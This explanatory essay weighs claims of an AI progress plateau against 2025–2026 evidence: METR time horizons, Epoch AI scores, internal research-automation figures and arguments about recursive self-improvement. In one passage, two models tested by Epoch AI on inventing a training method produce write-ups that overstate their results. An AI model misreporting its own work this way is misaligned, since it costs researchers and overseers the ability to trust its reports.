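The most widely discussed claims of a plateau followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Many people had expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and Gary Marcus called the new model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Even people who took short timelines seriously saw less progress than they had thought possible. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had found some of the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and that pace might have meant a time horizon of eight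 hours by then. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate but had not included any very large jumps.

GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend on Epoch AI's index, with a score of 150.0 against a trend value of 150.1 for its release date. It scored 24 points above GPT-4 but only 3 above o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. People who compared GPT-5 with the model they had used the week before saw a small improvement, because they already had most of the gains made since GPT-4.

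In a December 2024 talk, Sutskever said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. In the 2025 interview about the "age of research", he described 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling, when companies could reliably improve models by adding data and computing power to a known method. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would now transform the results. He was also struck that models do so well on difficult tests and still make elementary mistakes, such as bringing back one bug when they fix another. He thought the basic problem was that they generalise much worse than people.

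OpenAI's loss figures suggest that he was right about pretraining at that time, since they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Yet over the same period the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by nearly 30 points. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* observes that the faster trend began in early 2024, when people were saying that pretraining was hitting a wall. AI kept improving after gains from pretraining had nearly levelled off because reinforcement learning became the main source of progress.

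The remaining argument for a plateau is that reinforcement learning becomes harder to scale up once it takes a large share of a developer's computing budget. A developer that uses 1% of its budget on reinforcement learning can make it 50 times larger by increasing the total budget by about half, but one that already uses 50% would need a total budget more than 25 times as large. The rapid gains since 2024 could therefore be a one-off, produced as the computing used for reinforcement learning catches up with that used for pretraining. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January 2026 results, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and, for this reason, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

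Here is what has happened to the evidence since GPT-5:

| Measure | August 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch AI's index | 150 | 174 |
| METR's doubling time | About 135 days during 2025 | About 110 days |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Falling by about 0.022 a year | Falling by about 0.156 a year |

The index gained as much in these 15 months as in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A doubling time of 110 days equals tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, though it could still come in 2027. Pretraining has also started to improve again, which gives developers a second source of gains if reinforcement learning slows.

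The evidence that progress sped up again during 2026 is weaker. In January METR put the doubling time for models since 2024 at 89 days, which is shorter than its November figure, but the two estimates come from different tasks. The time horizons are therefore good evidence that progress moved to a faster exponential trend in 2024, but not that the doubling time keeps shrinking. The case for a further speed-up this year depends on OpenAI's loss figures, the estimate for Anthropic and a few index scores above the trend. None of the main measures shows a plateau, though an S-curve in its early stages would not show one either.

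Cotra's experience shows how easily people can overreact to one result. In January 2026, her median forecast for METR's longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a few weeks later, she decided that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. METR's November estimate of 27 hours was close to her original forecast, but it came from harder tasks, on which the same model would probably score lower.

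### Best performance and consistent performance

All of these trends mainly track the hardest tasks models can do, and show much less about how consistently models do easier ones. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. If it always fails the same questions and always gets the rest right, it will also answer 97% of them correctly on all of five tries. If its errors fall at random, it will answer only about 86% of them correctly on all five.

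A benchmark that gives each model one try per question can't show whether a model always gets certain questions wrong or makes mistakes at random. The difference matters because users can learn to avoid questions that a model always gets wrong, but they can't predict random mistakes. Random mistakes are a nuisance in a chat but could ruin a job with hundreds of steps if the model doesn't detect them.

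In METR's repeated runs, GPT-5 failed some tasks of around two hours every time and others only sometimes. Across models, the 80% horizon on METR's software tasks has grown at much the same rate as the 50% horizon, so models have become more reliable at such work as well as more capable.

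## Whether the gains carry over to research and ordinary work

The sceptics' best current argument is that models do much worse on ordinary, untidy work than on tasks like METR's, so forecasters have been extrapolating the wrong trend. This used to be hard to test, because AI companies published little about how well AI did their own staff's work. OpenAI and Google released some figures on this in the second half of 2026.

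### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026), a futurist and novelist who was early to forecast cheap solar power, compares those figures with the forecasts, using time horizons at 80% success. He estimates a METR time horizon for each company's model from its score on Epoch AI's index. The estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114. He says the gap has been widening, but he doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no such data when they built their models.

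The internal horizons are very short, at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. I calculated these from Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which he gives as 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. A system that completes twelve-minute tasks only four times out of five doesn't seem close to being able to run a laboratory.

But much of the gap comes from the way Naam estimates the METR horizons. A 33-fold gap over 12 minutes implies a METR horizon of 6.6 hours, whereas Huxiu gives GPT-6 Astra an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. By that figure, the gap inside OpenAI is only about sixfold, though this is rough because OpenAI's researchers may have used other models too. If the internal horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a sixfold gap would mean a delay of about nine months, and a 33-fold gap would mean about 18 months. Naam's more serious claim is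 that the internal horizons are growing much more slowly than that.

### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, describes the method behind such figures. An AI classifier reviews researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long a person would have taken, and assesses whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes and counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

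OpenAI published newer figures in November, which used an updated method and counted only successes without human help. The table's first two rows give the success rates that EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. The last two come from fitting METR's curve to those rates, treating tasks in the first band as 2.8 hours long and those in the second as 5.7 hours long.

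| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The last row is the least certain because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data, but it is close to Naam's 12 minutes and fits his claim of slow growth. OpenAI's researchers can apparently hand over much longer tasks than in March if they accept that half will fail, but the tasks they can rely on an agent to finish are hardly any longer.

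METR found no such split on its software tasks. One possible explanation, which Naam's post discusses as an objection, is that some of the tasks are impossible. If a tenth of them were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If a fifth were impossible, it would have to succeed at all the rest, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero however capable it was. The 50% horizon would change much less. The success rates have no human score for comparison, so they don't show how often a researcher would finish the same tasks without asking anyone for help.

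OpenAI and METR may also measure task length differently, since METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's own researchers would take, a task that counts as 12 minutes at OpenAI might count as an hour at METR. That difference would account for most of a sixfold gap.

Researchers also choose what to delegate, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that some of the improvement could come from better choices. But people who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. An otherwise successful task also counts as a failure if the researcher steps in to explain what they wanted, even if the agent did nothing wrong. A ratio between OpenAI's and METR's time horizons therefore partly reflects messier work, which is what Naam wants to measure, and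 partly a different way of measuring time and stricter rules for success.

No single time horizon describes agents' work at OpenAI. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of jobs involving monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those involving writing the code that serves models to users. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and would not be surprised if some were short.

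Google's own conclusion supports Naam better than the ratios do, because it concerns research as a whole. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts of the work are becoming automated, with people still involved.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

Company records leave a lot to interpretation, so it helps to test AI on a research problem directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so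 it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from research rather than memory. Tests like this don't stay useful for long, because each new model is trained on more of the answers.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two projects are a tiny sample, and the field moves fast enough that a July result may be out of date. The split between good engineering and poor research is more interesting than the two rejections.

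METR's results show a similar split. On coding and optimisation tasks, where the model has a clear target, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also set tasks that depend on judgement. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, though from a lower level.

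AI doesn't always do well when a program can check the answer. The models Epoch AI tested could measure how well each attempt worked and had a generous budget, yet they did badly. They seem to have lacked a good idea to try. This is odd, given that AI has found original proofs of famous conjectures. One possible explanation is that a model can check a step in a proof quickly and cheaply, so it can try thousands of bad ideas, while each training experiment takes time and costs money.

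The weakness may already be shrinking. According to The Rundown AI, researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November post criticised the agents' judgement, complained of "AI slop" and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

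### How slow steps limit the total

Suppose AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k and leaves the rest alone. The whole project then goes faster by:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

If AI makes 80% of a 100-day project ten times faster, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. The work that AI didn't speed up then takes 71% of the time. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never be more than five times as fast.

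OpenAI similarly expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and it names computing power for experiments as another limit. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, but high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company has not shown that this work produces 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per researcher did reach a record, though OpenAI also had far more computing power than the year before.

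The formula is too pessimistic in one respect. It assumes that people go on doing the same steps in the same proportions, whereas they can do more of whatever has become cheap. A team with almost unlimited programmers might analyse each experiment more thoroughly and run fewer of them. Economists often describe this kind of substitution with a formula in which labour L and computing power C have equal weight:

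research speed = √(L × C)

Here is how the two formulas compare if half the work is labour and computing power stays the same:

| Labour becomes faster by | Total speed-up with fixed steps | Total speed-up with substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 |

So two people who agree about how much AI helps researchers can disagree enormously about what follows. A post by Thomas Kwa of METR and the comments under it suggest a way to test the first formula. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and everything else were a strict bottleneck, they could at most double their code output, however fast coding became. A larger increase would mean that AI had also sped up the rest of the work, that the bottleneck wasn't strict, or that much of the code was wasted.

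### Whether the loop could run away

Unlike other work, AI research produces systems that can help with further AI research. The case for expecting recursive self-improvement soon relies heavily on METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers' labour much more than twice as effective. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. AI has not sped up the growth in computing power, so algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. By the square-root formula above, with no extra computing power, labour must have become about four to nine times as effective. Cotra raises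 the estimate to perhaps ten times because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. If the effect compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. The reasoning behind it magnifies small errors, since squaring a range of two to three gives a range of four to nine. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, which seems to match, but an informal report deserves less weight than a survey. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier risk report from Anthropic, thought that even a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and framing and partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

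In September, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) had made the opposite case. Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but he calculates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In his view, keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources because ideas become harder to find. Developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

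A toy model shows what is at stake in that number. Suppose each unit of progress in AI produces a further f units, because the improved AI contributes to research. Those f units produce f² more, and so on:

total progress = 1 + f + f² + … = 1 / (1 − f), as long as f is less than 1

The loop sustains itself once f reaches 1. If Naam is right that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for that, f is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and feedback adds only 11% to 25% to what people would have achieved without it. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues infer, f is about 0.4. That is at least twice Naam's figure but less than half of what the loop needs to sustain itself.

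So the disagreement is about whether f is rising. It rises as AI takes over more steps of research and falls as ideas get harder to find. On the first effect, The Rundown AI cites Anthropic's own index, on which Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude made some of the ratings itself. On the second, METR saw no clear obstacle to the present pace continuing for another year, and Basu (2026), in *AI's great divergence*, adds that some confidential evidence suggested the acceleration may be speeding up. Mowshowitz takes the report to mean that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

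Naam's September argument that there were no signs of a runaway acceleration now looks weaker, at least for Anthropic. His complaint about Anthropic's redactions is fair, though, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, an objection that Naam's November post also addresses. That would reconcile METR's finding with Google's, but OpenAI's best public model roughly ties with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's unreleased models may still be far ahead. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and writes that he "could well be next".

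### What programmers ship

Most programmers don't work at AI companies, and two studies from 2026 looked at how AI affects their output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This suggests a gain in speed without an obvious loss of quality, though developers could also have raised the count by splitting one change into two.

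Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. The bottleneck formula can reproduce the gap between coding and releases. If coding made up about 36% of the work of producing a release and became 2.8 times as fast, with nothing else changed, releases would rise by 30%. The rest of the work would be things like deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to agree.

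A reader of Kwa's post described the same problem in product development. Their company can now test more ideas in code, and more cheaply, but finds good ones about as often as before.

Checking can also become the slow step. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others the day after it released its batch of mathematical results in October. People found those errors quickly because a proof is either right or wrong, whereas a mistaken decision about what product to build can take years to discover.

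Some work outside software has sped up more than one would expect from the release figures. Basu reports OpenAI's claim that its models helped the chipmaker AMD make a year's progress in chip design in less than five months. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim, but a large gain is plausible because a program can check many of the steps in chip design.

### Direction, speed and scale

The philosopher Dan Williams thinks both sides tend to conflate the question of where AI is going with the question of how fast and how far it will go. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a view made up of three claims: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Each claim involves both questions. Williams is broadly sympathetic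 to the sceptics, but he thinks their best arguments show at most that the process will be slower, more uneven and more gradual than the view's proponents expect.

Naam's evidence fits that description well. Even by OpenAI's strict count, success on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months. Naam expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology, and disputes only the explosion. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's September essay, takes no position on whether the explosion will happen. He doubts that it matters much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way.

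Speed matters more than Smith allows, since a gradual change would give governments and companies time to see what goes wrong and fix it. Williams finds none of the sceptics' arguments he knows of decisive, so he thinks sceptics have to allow that their opponents might be right about speed as well. He thinks that possibility should weigh heavily on what societies decide to do.
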